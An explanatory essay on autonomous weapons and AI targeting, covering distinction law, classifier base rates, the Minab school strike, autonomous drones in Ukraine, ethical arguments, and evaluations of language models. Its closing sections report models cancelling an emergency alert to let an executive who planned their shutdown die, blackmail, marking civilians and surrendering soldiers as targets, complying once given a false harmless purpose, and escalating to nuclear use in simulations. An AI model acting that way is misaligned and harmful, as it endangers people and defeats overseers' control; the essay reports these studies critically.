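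The main proposals of 2026 also leave this question open. The bills in Congress govern the Pentagon, and the elements adopted in Geneva that September refer only to humanitarian law, so neither would bind a city's police. Human Rights Watch's 2025 treaty proposal would cover policing as well as war, but only for autonomous weapons. A city that wants to allow remotely controlled weapons could add the missing steps to its own rules. It could require the robot to carry equipment that lets police talk to the suspect, and require the officer who approves lethal force to record which alternatives remained, why each would fail, and who would be in danger if the police waited.

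## Can the system tell lawful targets from everyone else?

Software can recognise some military objects, such as warships and radars, well enough to be useful where there are few civilians. Telling whether a person is a lawful target is much harder, because it depends on facts a camera may not show, such as which side he is helping or whether he is trying to surrender. Where nearly everyone in view is a civilian, even a classifier that is rarely wrong can flag more civilians than fighters as targets.

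### What distinction requires

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants, military objectives and civilians taking a direct part in hostilities. A state's combatants are the members of its armed forces, apart from medics and chaplains. In a war against an armed group, the group's members whose continuous function is to fight are also lawful targets under the ICRC's 2009 guidance.

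The same guidance counts an act as direct participation if it is likely to do enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is designed to support one side against the other. The last condition can depend on what the person intends. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He takes part in hostilities if he wants to help the enemy but not if he steals for personal gain, though drone video of the two thefts would look much the same.

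Soldiers who surrender are hors de combat, but states have never agreed on a sign for surrender. France and Belgium, among others, treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate. A wounded soldier may lie still, wave incoherently in pain, or crawl towards the enemy to get help. Sensor data can look much the same whether a man is putting down his rifle or about to raise it. The ICRC adds that an army that released swarms of weapons unable to recognise such people might be violating the legal ban on denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

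Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. The United States is not a party to that treaty. The Pentagon used to deny in its law-of-war manual that any such presumption bound US forces, but it adopted a similar one in 2023. Neither text sets a percentage threshold for doubt. In the ICRC's view, the attacker has to assess whether there are enough indicators in each situation to warrant an attack.

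Attackers must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians, give a warning where circumstances permit, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected. The duty to cancel is hard to fulfil with a drone that has lost its link, because its operators cannot see its camera feed.

### A tank and a rifle

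Recognising a tank settles most of the legal question for a software system, because tanks, like fighter jets, warships and military radars, are military objectives "by nature". Destroying the tank must still offer a definite military advantage, which destroying a burnt-out wreck would not. Other objects, such as a hotel that houses troops or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use. A civilian truck that an army has requisitioned is a lawful target only while it serves the army.

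A weapon that searches for such trucks might also attack similar ones full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Its test is whether the target's legal status will probably stay the same between activation and strike, as a warship's would over six hours but a soldier's might not, since a soldier can become hors de combat in a second.

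A rifle is much weaker evidence that someone is a lawful target. Police officers, farmers and guards carry rifles, and the law lets army medics carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. A soldier who holds his rifle above his head may be surrendering. An unarmed man who phones in the positions of enemy troops may be a lawful target. Even a perfect rifle detector would therefore flag some people it is unlawful to attack and miss some lawful targets.

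### A hundred lawful targets among 10,000 people

Suppose a drone surveys a town of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are lawful targets. Its classifier flags 95% of the lawful targets (95 people) and 1% of everyone else (99 people). Only 49% of the flags are correct, so a commander who attacked everyone flagged would kill more people who are not lawful targets than people who are. The manufacturer could still truthfully advertise the classifier as 99% accurate, because it sorts 9,896 of the 10,000 people correctly.

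If 1,000 of the 10,000 are lawful targets, the same software produces 950 correct flags and 90 wrong ones, so 91% of its flags are correct. Nobody can work out how far to trust a flag without an estimate of how many lawful targets are in view, and in a war that estimate may be rough.

If a second source, such as intercepted phone calls, passes 90% of the correct flags and only 10% of the wrong ones, 85 or 86 correct flags and about 10 wrong ones remain in the first case. About 90% of the remaining flags are then correct.

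| Lawful targets among 10,000 people | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct | Share correct after an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 100 | 9% | 46% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 91% | 99% |

With the check, the army misses 14 or 15 of the 100 lawful targets instead of five. In the search for ten fighters in the whole town, most of the flags that remain after the check are still wrong.

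If a system is wrong about half the people it flags as lawful targets, a flag surely leaves the kind of doubt in which the law presumes that a person is a civilian. People will disagree about whether it is enough for 90% of flags to be correct. At that rate, about one strike in ten would hit someone the law protects, not counting bystanders.

### When both sources make the same mistake

The improvement from 49% to 90% depends on the second source making different mistakes from the first. Suppose the classifier flags a man partly because he visited a house that an intelligence database lists as a weapons store. The phone check then confirms him as a target because he often phones the same house. If the house is actually a bakery, both sources have made the same mistake, and their agreement gives the commander no further evidence that the man is a lawful target.

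Some wrong flags may have a shared cause like this, and the check may pass those as readily as correct ones, 90% of the time. With 100 lawful targets in the town, the result is:

| Share of wrong flags with a shared cause | Wrong flags that pass the check | Share of remaining flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90% |
| One in ten | 18 | 83% |
| Half | 50 | 63% |
| All | 89 | 49% |

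If only one wrong flag in ten has a cause shared by both sources, nearly twice as many wrong flags pass as when the sources are independent. If all of them do, the second source adds no information, although it still makes the case for each strike look stronger. The value of a rule that requires a second source, like the one in the House bill, therefore depends on how independent the two sources are.

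Human sources can fail together as well. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. He doesn't explain why the reports agreed. Perhaps men who have just heard that the enemy is near tend to see the enemy when something moves.

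### The school at Minab

The strike on the school in Minab seems to have been a similar failure on a much larger scale. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry put the number of children killed at about 120. By mid-March, a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault, an official told Michigan Public (2026).

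The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* (2026) gives the chronology. By 2017, commercial satellite images showed walls and entrances that separated the school from the compound. Images from 2018 showed a football pitch and children's play markings. In 2019 a US analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system not connected to the main database staff use to develop targets. Analysts reviewed the building again in later years, but nobody updated the database.

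Most of what is known about the inquiry comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the findings would not be released until after the 3 November elections. The findings were still unpublished on 23 October.

The officials' account of AI's role is fairly consistent. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, citing Bloomberg, reports that some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that Maven helped reduce the work on target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm teams, which map where civilians are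 and suggest less dangerous options, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site before the attack.

According to Hindustan Times, Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had already cited sources who blamed people with outdated information, not AI. EconoTimes relays a later Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. Even if it did, software that recommends a building because the database lists it as military has not malfunctioned. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack.

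The software and the people who checked its output were not separate sources in the sense of the example above, because both apparently relied on the same outdated record. A missile that recognised the building perfectly would still have hit the school, so the available accounts give little reason to blame image recognition. The clearer failure is one of precaution, since attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target. Comparing old and new images was feasible and would have shown the walls and the playground, but Semafor reported that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for this.

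The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Its report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

An article in Lawfare argues that AI spreads the effects of bad data at "unprecedented speed and scale", and the 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours support that. But software is well suited to comparing thousands of old and new photographs, which no headquarters has enough analysts to do by hand. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a tool to Maven that looks for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. The tool would have helped at Minab if it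 had been able to read recent images or the 2019 note, though connecting the two databases might have helped just as much.

### What a test would have to show

Unlike buildings, vehicles and people move, and a drone searching for them has to recognise them in whatever weather there is. In the early tests of Maven reported by Just Security, snow halved the software's accuracy at recognising tanks. Newer software probably does much better. A more serious problem is that the reported figures cover only how often the software recognised a tank. They omit how often it mistook something else, such as a tractor, for a tank, which is the error that matters most to civilians.

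An enemy also changes the conditions deliberately. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, describes an exercise in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) in which engineers spent several days training a detector on US Marines walking around in front of it, then challenged them to reach it unseen. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted the whole way, two hid under a cardboard box, and another dressed as a fir tree. The software had apparently learned to recognise people walking, whereas a human guard would have noticed a moving box.

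The Marines' tricks made the software miss people, which is a problem for the army. The danger to civilians comes when the army reacts. If enemy soldiers start to dress as farmers and engineers retrain the software to catch them, it will probably also flag more real farmers.

In the town example, for 95% of flags to be correct without a second source, the classifier could wrongly flag only five of the 9,900 people who are not targets, or about one in 2,000. To show an error rate this low with 95% confidence, testers would have to run the software on about 6,000 such people without a single wrong flag, or about 9,400 with one wrong flag. Six thousand video frames of the same twelve actors would not be enough, because the software would tend to repeat the same successes and mistakes. If the error rate might differ between day and night, or between an empty road and a market, testers would need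 about 6,000 people for each condition.

A useful test would also include police officers and medics with rifles, farmers carrying long tools, wounded soldiers, and soldiers who surrender in several ways. Actors can't fully stand in for these people, because someone pretending to surrender in a test knows that nobody will shoot.

An error rate per image can badly understate the risk to civilians from a weapon that loiters. Suppose a drone circles over a village and examines each person 30 times, with a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a civilian as a target each time. If the errors were independent, the chance of wrongly flagging a given civilian at least once would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. Mistakes about the same person are usually related, so the true chance would be lower, but testers should still report errors per person per flight.

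Even a good test result applies only to the software version and kind of camera tested, in similar terrain and weather, against an enemy who behaves as the enemy did in the test. The ICRC argues that weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, because an adversary may hack them, feed them false signals or use other countermeasures. It expects the user to understand how the sensors respond to darkness, weather and deception in the place where the weapon will operate. A weapon that passed its tests in a desert could therefore be unfit for a snowy town, and a later software update might invalidate the results.

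The HALO Act would require tests with a realistic civilian presence, but Just Security finds that the bills in Congress give little guidance on what a successful test should demonstrate. A simple addition would require the Pentagon to list the conditions in which it has tested a weapon and to prohibit its use in any others.

### Two attacks in Ukraine

Field evidence about weapons that find their own targets is scarce and hard to interpret. In 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told *New Scientist* about a test near Bakhmut roughly two years earlier. A Ukrainian unit sent ten quadcopters to search a stretch of the front line and attack whatever their software recognised. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

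The quadcopters flew three to five kilometres before switching to full autonomy, according to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*. Their operators had no video and no way to intervene. Piloted drones that flew over afterwards found a few dead soldiers and a destroyed truck, but there is no footage of the attack. Kokhanovskyy was not at the test, according to Головне в Україні's *Без оператора і без зв’язку*. He said Ukraine had not used the method more widely because the defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack.

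The account, if true, shows that such drones can kill, but it is no evidence that they can discriminate. Nobody has reported what the other drones did, how many people they flew past, or whether one of the dead men had been wounded or was trying to surrender. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* adds that it is unclear how well the drones selected targets compared with human pilots. The software was instructed to attack everything, so it had little to distinguish. The unit had already decided who was a target by choosing an area where it presumably expected to find only Russian soldiers. This is the favourable end of the base-rate table, where almost any flag is correct, but the instruction would become very dangerous if the unit were wrong about who was there.

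In the second case, on 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded by a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation into why Ukrainian experts think the drone was autonomous. It was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The experts read the unencrypted code on one of these computers and said it showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise.

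They believe that an operator sent the drone to that petrol station, where it was meant to pick out a propane tank by itself. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded there, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

This account comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the *Times* article. The physical evidence still fits the explanation well, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own.

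The operators had a duty to distinguish civilian objects from lawful targets when they selected the petrol station, so it would be a mistake to treat these deaths mainly as an error of recognition. A petrol station in a city is ordinarily a civilian object, and it becomes a lawful target only if, for example, the army fuels its vehicles there. Nothing in the reports suggests that the drone's software could tell the difference. If the drone had worked perfectly, it would have detonated a propane tank at the petrol station, which might have killed more people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, points out that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", but they also selected the petrol station where the drone would look for that category.

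### Do people do better?

People also misidentify targets, sometimes even when they have plenty of time. On 29 August 2021, American personnel used drones to follow a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours. They concluded that the driver was moving explosives for Islamic State. He was an aid worker, and the containers he had loaded held water. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

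However, a few notorious cases are not enough to calculate an error rate. An army would also have to count the attacks in which its soldiers were right and the times they correctly held their fire, which leave little trace. The early Maven tests are useful because they measured human analysts and software on the same task. The analysts did better than the software, but they still failed to identify a tank, one of the most recognisable objects on a battlefield, about one time in six.

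Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little they could misidentify, but he argues that they cannot replace a person in close-range ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window may be hanging up washing or aiming a rifle. Soldiers judge such scenes from context and behaviour, whereas software compares pixels with patterns it has learned.

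His distinction accurately describes where software fails today. His stronger claim, that AI "structurally" cannot do this work, is harder to establish. His own account complicates it, because he fired on the wrong place despite having elite soldiers, air support and years of training. He concedes that software might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. Civilians' safety depends on which errors people and machines make in the same conditions, and a general contrast between judgement and computation cannot settle that.

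The case for machines is strong in narrow settings. The ICRC accepts that a weapon triggered by the sonar signature, shape and course of a type of enemy submarine is less likely to attack a merchant ship. Similarly, few civilian objects emit a signal like a radar's. Software doesn't get tired after twenty hours or see enemies because it has been told to expect them. It could plausibly distinguish targets better than an exhausted crew if it only had to recognise a narrow class of objects in a place with few civilians. But the setting has to be narrow in practice. Ramos counts airspace as favourable, yet the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado was operating under a sky full of friendly aircraft.

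The argument for machines is even stronger when their task is to stop an attack. A drone could carry software that looks only for signs that a target is protected, such as raised hands, a stretcher or a school playground, and calls off the attack when it finds one. A human would still have to establish that the target was lawful. If the software misclassified a soldier's stretch as surrender, the army would lose one chance to attack him. Enemy soldiers could exploit the software by pretending to surrender, so an army would have to decide how many false surrenders it could accept. It could accept more with a drone than with a patrol, because there would be no soldiers with the drone to ambush.

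## Must the system understand that it is killing?

No law requires a weapon to understand that it is killing. Some philosophers argue on ethical grounds that a machine that can't grasp the value of a soldier's life wrongs him by killing him, even if he is a lawful target. Their argument has some force, but it depends on treating the machine as more than a tool. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, language models often stated the law correctly and then broke it in simulations, which adds a practical worry.

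### Four things "understanding" might mean

A drone can tell a soldier from a farmer without representing death. In the weakest sense, a system understands that it is killing if it represents that its action will cause someone to die. Testers could check this by changing the facts. If software marks a truck for attack, it should predict deaths when the truck has a crew and none when the truck is an empty decoy, even if nobody has used a word like "kill".

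In a more demanding sense, understanding means applying the relevant rules to the situation. If the launcher's crew of three climb out with their hands raised, the system should recognise that it may no longer attack them. A good way to test this is to use pairs of cases that differ in one respect. The system's answer should change when the crew surrender, but not when the tester translates the question into another language.

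A system might pass both tests and still not appreciate the value of a life. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow calls ethics "a realm of meanings". Rules might separate murder from other killing, but he thinks no set of rules captures why murder is a great evil. A system that picks victims by their nationality presumably lacks this understanding. Good behaviour is weaker evidence that a system has it, because rules alone might produce the same behaviour.

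The strongest sense of understanding is consciousness, meaning that the system experiences something when it acts. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in machines. Language models learn from much text written by troubled people, so a model's statement that it is troubled is weak evidence that it feels anything.

Something can understand killing in one of these senses but not in another. A dog is probably conscious but can't apply the rule of proportionality, while a program might predict deaths and apply rules without experiencing anything. A law requiring weapons to "understand" killing would therefore have to specify which sense applies.

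### What soldiers owe each other

If an enemy may kill a combatant with a rifle or a cruise missile, it is hard to explain why killing him with an autonomous weapon would wrong him. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins base their explanation on what soldiers give up when they enlist.

On their account, a volunteer gives up his right not to be targeted, but only towards enemy combatants who follow the rules and serve a basically just state. He does so because other countries also need people to defend them, and because enemy soldiers give up the same right towards him. He doesn't waive his right to life altogether, so an ordinary civilian who shoots him, or an enemy who kills him wantonly, still wrongs him.

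Only someone who can bear duties can receive this permission. Skerker and colleagues list ten requirements, including the freedom to refrain from acting, interests of one's own, and the ability to judge when other people's rights should restrain one. They grant that a future weapon might recognise surrender, obey the law and act just as a responsible person would, but they think it would still not qualify. They argue that one must care about one's own life to appreciate that another person has only one, and they cannot conceive of a machine that fears death or enjoys life.

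Skerker and colleagues argue that an officer cannot pass his own permission to kill to the machine. They compare him to an accountant, who isn't entitled to send a client's confidential papers to another firm just because the client lets her see them.

That comparison also shows where the argument is weak, because an accountant who runs the figures through tax software has not betrayed anyone. The argument depends on whether an autonomous weapon is more like the other firm or the software. Skerker and colleagues accept that an unsophisticated weapon is only a means by which a person kills, so their objection covers only machines that are sophisticated enough to do the targeting themselves but cannot bear duties.

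Suppose one drone attacks anything with a launcher's heat pattern, while another first checks for stretchers and raised hands. By this reasoning, the second, more careful drone is more likely to count as "outsourcing" the killing, which is odd because a launcher's crew would surely rather face it.

The argument also assumes that soldiers on both sides of a war have equal moral permission to kill each other, which some philosophers reject. Skerker and colleagues mainly want to explain why so many people find the idea of using these weapons grotesque, and they don't claim to settle whether armies may use them. One of the three admits that being killed by a robot doesn't strike him as worse than being killed by a terrorist.

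### Respect and consciousness

Sparrow starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that even in war people must treat those they attack as persons. An attacker does this partly by considering whether the target has a right not to be attacked. Sparrow writes that if a machine makes the decision, then in some fundamental sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die.

He raises the best objection himself, which is that a robot may be just a tool unless it is a moral agent. The relationship that matters would then be between the officer who sends it and the people she means to kill. She may not know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates. Skerker and colleagues add that Nagel was mainly concerned with the victim. An attack respects a man if it targets him for something he chose to do, such as becoming a combatant, and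 a discriminating machine could select targets on that basis.

Sparrow ultimately bases his objection on what sending a robot to kill expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no suffering, but it is still wrong because it shows contempt for his humanity, and society partly determines which acts show contempt. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to allowing robots to kill, and concludes that using them is disrespectful. The objection therefore doesn't depend on what happens inside the machine, but it does depend on public attitudes, which could change. If people came to see autonomous weapons as they now see guided missiles, much of the disrespect would disappear. Public revulsion might also rest on a belief that the machines are inaccurate, in which case more accurate machines would weaken it.

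Before writing the argument about combatants with Skerker, Purves and Jenkins had based an argument on consciousness. Acting for a reason seems to require beliefs and desires, and these probably require conscious experience. A machine without it can't kill for any reason, right or wrong, so if most soldiers killed out of hatred, this argument would favour replacing them with machines. Skerker and colleagues now hold that what matters is the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not a soldier uses it.

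### Missiles, hardened soldiers and accurate machines

Missiles and mines understand nothing, and armies have used them for generations. Skerker and colleagues can explain the missile, because the officer who fires it does the targeting. This explanation is harder to apply to mines. A mine kills whoever steps on it, and the soldier who buried it may not know who that will be. If burying a mine counts as targeting its victims, it is unclear why launching a drone with a narrow target profile does not. Sparrow notes that the comparison with mines can also count against autonomous weapons, since many people are uneasy about mines.

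Human soldiers often don't reflect either. Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international law, argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly. Real soldiers are subject to bias, fear and exhaustion. Skerker and colleagues could answer that a hardened soldier who feels little when he kills can still grapple with what he has done. But they also think sending sadistic sociopaths to fight would wrong the enemy, because such killers lack that ability. No army can reliably screen out every such person, yet few people conclude that no army may fight. If this is a wrong, it seems that other considerations can outweigh it.

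Accuracy is the most obvious of these considerations. Suppose (the figures are invented) that human crews kill five of every 100 soldiers who try to surrender, and machines kill one. A soldier who could choose his enemy in advance would have a strong reason to choose the machines. This is awkward for Skerker and colleagues, who derive soldiers' permissions partly from rules that benefit soldiers on both sides. They would reply that a machine can't hold a permission, so nobody can give it one. But soldiers might instead permit enemy officers to use such machines, and it isn't clear why they couldn't agree to that.

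Sparrow distrusts appeals to what potential victims would prefer. He argues that civilians who must choose between dangerous robots and more dangerous soldiers are coerced, so their choosing the robots does not make the attack acceptable. He is right about that, but it is not a reason for an army to choose the option that kills more civilians.

The argument from dignity therefore seems to be a real but limited reason against autonomous killing. It is strongest when the machine is no more accurate than people, and much weaker if refusing to use the machine would lead to many deaths.

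### If the machine did understand

Skerker and colleagues' objection would not apply to a machine that valued its own life and understood what it meant to end someone else's, but its makers might then wrong the machine. To bear duties, a being must, among other things, have interests and be free to refrain. A being that met these requirements would presumably have claims of its own, and sending it to kill without its agreement would look like conscription.

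The army could ask the system whether it was willing to kill. If its designers had made it unable to refuse, it would not be free to refrain, so it could not hold the permission to kill. If it could refuse, it would be more like a soldier than a weapon, and the army might find just before an attack that its drones objected. Designers could try to prevent refusals by giving the system a strong desire to fight. It is doubtful whether a choice based on an installed desire is free, although people raised from childhood to be soldiers present a milder version of the same problem.

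Such a machine would also no longer be expendable. If it valued its life, obeying an order to hold its fire and accept destruction would be a sacrifice.

### Do models notice that they are helping to kill?

Language models that can read images have made it possible to test the weaker senses of understanding. On 17 November 2026 Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov of Vals, a San Francisco firm that evaluates AI, published a test of models from eight companies. According to IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed*, they built a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine with soldiers, civilians, villages and ambulances, generated nearly 200 views resembling drone footage, and asked the models to mark potential military targets.

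The table shows how often some of the models marked at least one target when the researchers simply asked them to, as reported by IBTimes UK and NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*.

| Model | Developer | Responses with at least one target marked |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 78% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 78% |
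| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 36% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 6% |

A high figure doesn't show that a model failed to understand the task, because marking an enemy tank can be lawful in a war and the model might know what the marks were for. It is more worrying that Opus 5.5 drew boxes around medical staff and, in one scene, 14 separate civilians, and that several models marked soldiers who were surrendering.

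Another part of the test bears more directly on understanding, because the researchers hid the purpose of the work by dividing it up. 24 Kanal, a Ukrainian news site, reports that they avoided asking the models to decide on a strike, which models usually refuse to do, and in some scenarios asked only whether people were visible. If a model answered yes, a simulated strike followed and the researchers showed the model the aftermath, after which most models continued to answer.

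In one such sequence, Opus 5.5 helped to identify four adults, who were civilians or surrendering soldiers, and two small children. Simulated explosives then hit all six. According to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, the model wrote that "my answers appear to be serving as the confirmation step before strikes on people", and said that it would not continue and was troubled that it hadn't stopped sooner. The model could evidently connect its answers with the deaths once the images showed the link, so it had some understanding in the weakest sense, but it stopped only after the strikes.

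It would be unfair to expect much more from a model given only the first question, because a mountain-rescue team also asks whether people are visible in drone video, and refusing to answer would leave climbers on the mountain. The model needs to know what will happen after it answers, but a user who expects a refusal has reason to withhold that. When the researchers gave a false, harmless account of the purpose, several models complied far more often. GPT-6 Astra's compliance rate rose from 6% to 92%.

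*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) examines a similar problem between machines, in which one model passes a harmful task to a subordinate model in cleaned-up language. The subordinate counts as having fully carried out the harmful task if its work advances the original goal, however innocent its instructions looked. This is a sensible way to measure danger, but it does not show what the subordinate understood, since the instructions may have contained nothing that revealed the harm.

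The Vals researchers also used real satellite images of Minab, where American missiles hit a primary school in February 2026. When the models were asked for military targets, Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials (69%), while OpenAI's three models never marked it. With so few trials, the true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be from about half to four-fifths, and results for one school are weak evidence about schools in general.

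These results all concern commercial models, which may behave differently from the versions companies supply to armed forces. Anthropic called the outcomes "not acceptable" but pointed out that the test assessed image recognition, not Claude's part in any real operation. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they were developing further safeguards. 24 Kanal, citing the US Congressional Research Service, reports that the Pentagon does not yet use the most advanced models directly in autonomous weapons.

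### Knowing the law and keeping it

Models do much better when someone asks them outright to break the law. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight models prompts that openly asked for violations of humanitarian law, such as advice on targeting civilians. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that most models refused more than 90% of the 322 prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4o refused over 98%. Some refusals were curt, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained its refusals 80% of the time.

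Wilkins reports in *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel His Boat Strike Was* that GenAI.mil, the chatbot service the Pentagon launched for its staff, described an order to kill two survivors of a boat strike as "unambiguously illegal". Sparrow, writing before today's language models, doubted that computers would be able to track concepts such as intention and legitimacy in the foreseeable future, but today's models often can, at least in conversation.

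Applying the law takes more than refusing unlawful requests, because a model may give an unlawful answer to a commander's lawful question. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine models on military decisions and scored how far their choices complied with legal constraints, how often they identified those constraints, and how often they refused to take part.

| Model | Refusals | Compliance score | Constraints identified |
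|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 75.6% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 82.2% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.9% | 79.0% | 75.4% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1.5% | 35.0% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5% | 31.0% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7% | 38.5% | 30.2% |

*WARBENCH* concludes that how often a model refuses poorly predicts how lawfully it acts when it does take part. This holds among the larger models, where GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but acted slightly less lawfully. Across all nine models, refusal and lawfulness are more closely related than the conclusion suggests, because the three smallest models refused least and acted least lawfully.

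The small models matter because they are small enough for devices with little computing power. A drone that has lost its link might have to rely on a model like these, which had compliance scores below 40%. Disproportionate force was the most common violation across the benchmark (38%), followed by attacks on protected sites (27%). The models did much worse in cities and mountains than in conventional battles between similar forces.

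*ARMOR 2025* (2026) ran a broader test of 21 commercial models, using 519 prompts based on military doctrine, and also found what it calls critical gaps.

GPT-4o, one of the models that refused nearly every openly unlawful request, shows the clearest contrast between words and conduct. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, put GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 in charge of simulated countries in 90 crises across three regions. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The average score for civilian harm rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

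The two studies used different prompts, so they don't measure a change in one fixed ability. Drinkall also doesn't claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. A plausible reason for the difference is that the violation is explicit when a user asks for help targeting civilians, so the model only has to object. In a simulated war, the civilian object is one option on a list, several moves into a crisis, and the model has to identify the problem while pursuing another goal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* warns that refusals may not survive long exchanges or more autonomous use.

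### Choosing who dies

Some experiments make the death explicit. In a 2025 Anthropic test, an executive who plans to shut a model down is trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and the model can cancel the automatic alert to the emergency services. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces results in which GPT-4.5 cancelled the alert in 7% of runs, Claude Opus 4 in 65% and DeepSeek-R1 in 94%.

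He calls the scenario particularly contrived, and the models are now old. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on a related test about blackmail, but that doesn't establish how newer models would treat the man in the server room. The result is still relevant because the death was not hidden from the models, and if they represented it correctly, that did not stop them.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play national leaders in nuclear crises, over 21 games and 329 turns in all. Jacobs reports in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* gives the same figure for "nuclear signalling", which could include threats. No model fully surrendered or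 gave way to its opponent. Tong Zhao, a Princeton researcher quoted by Jacobs, suggests that the models may not understand "stakes" as people do.

That may be true, but the games can't establish it. Human players also take risks in war games that they would never take in office, because nobody dies. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) cautions that the scenarios were extreme, with governments often facing a first strike or annihilation, and that the findings don't carry over to the real world.

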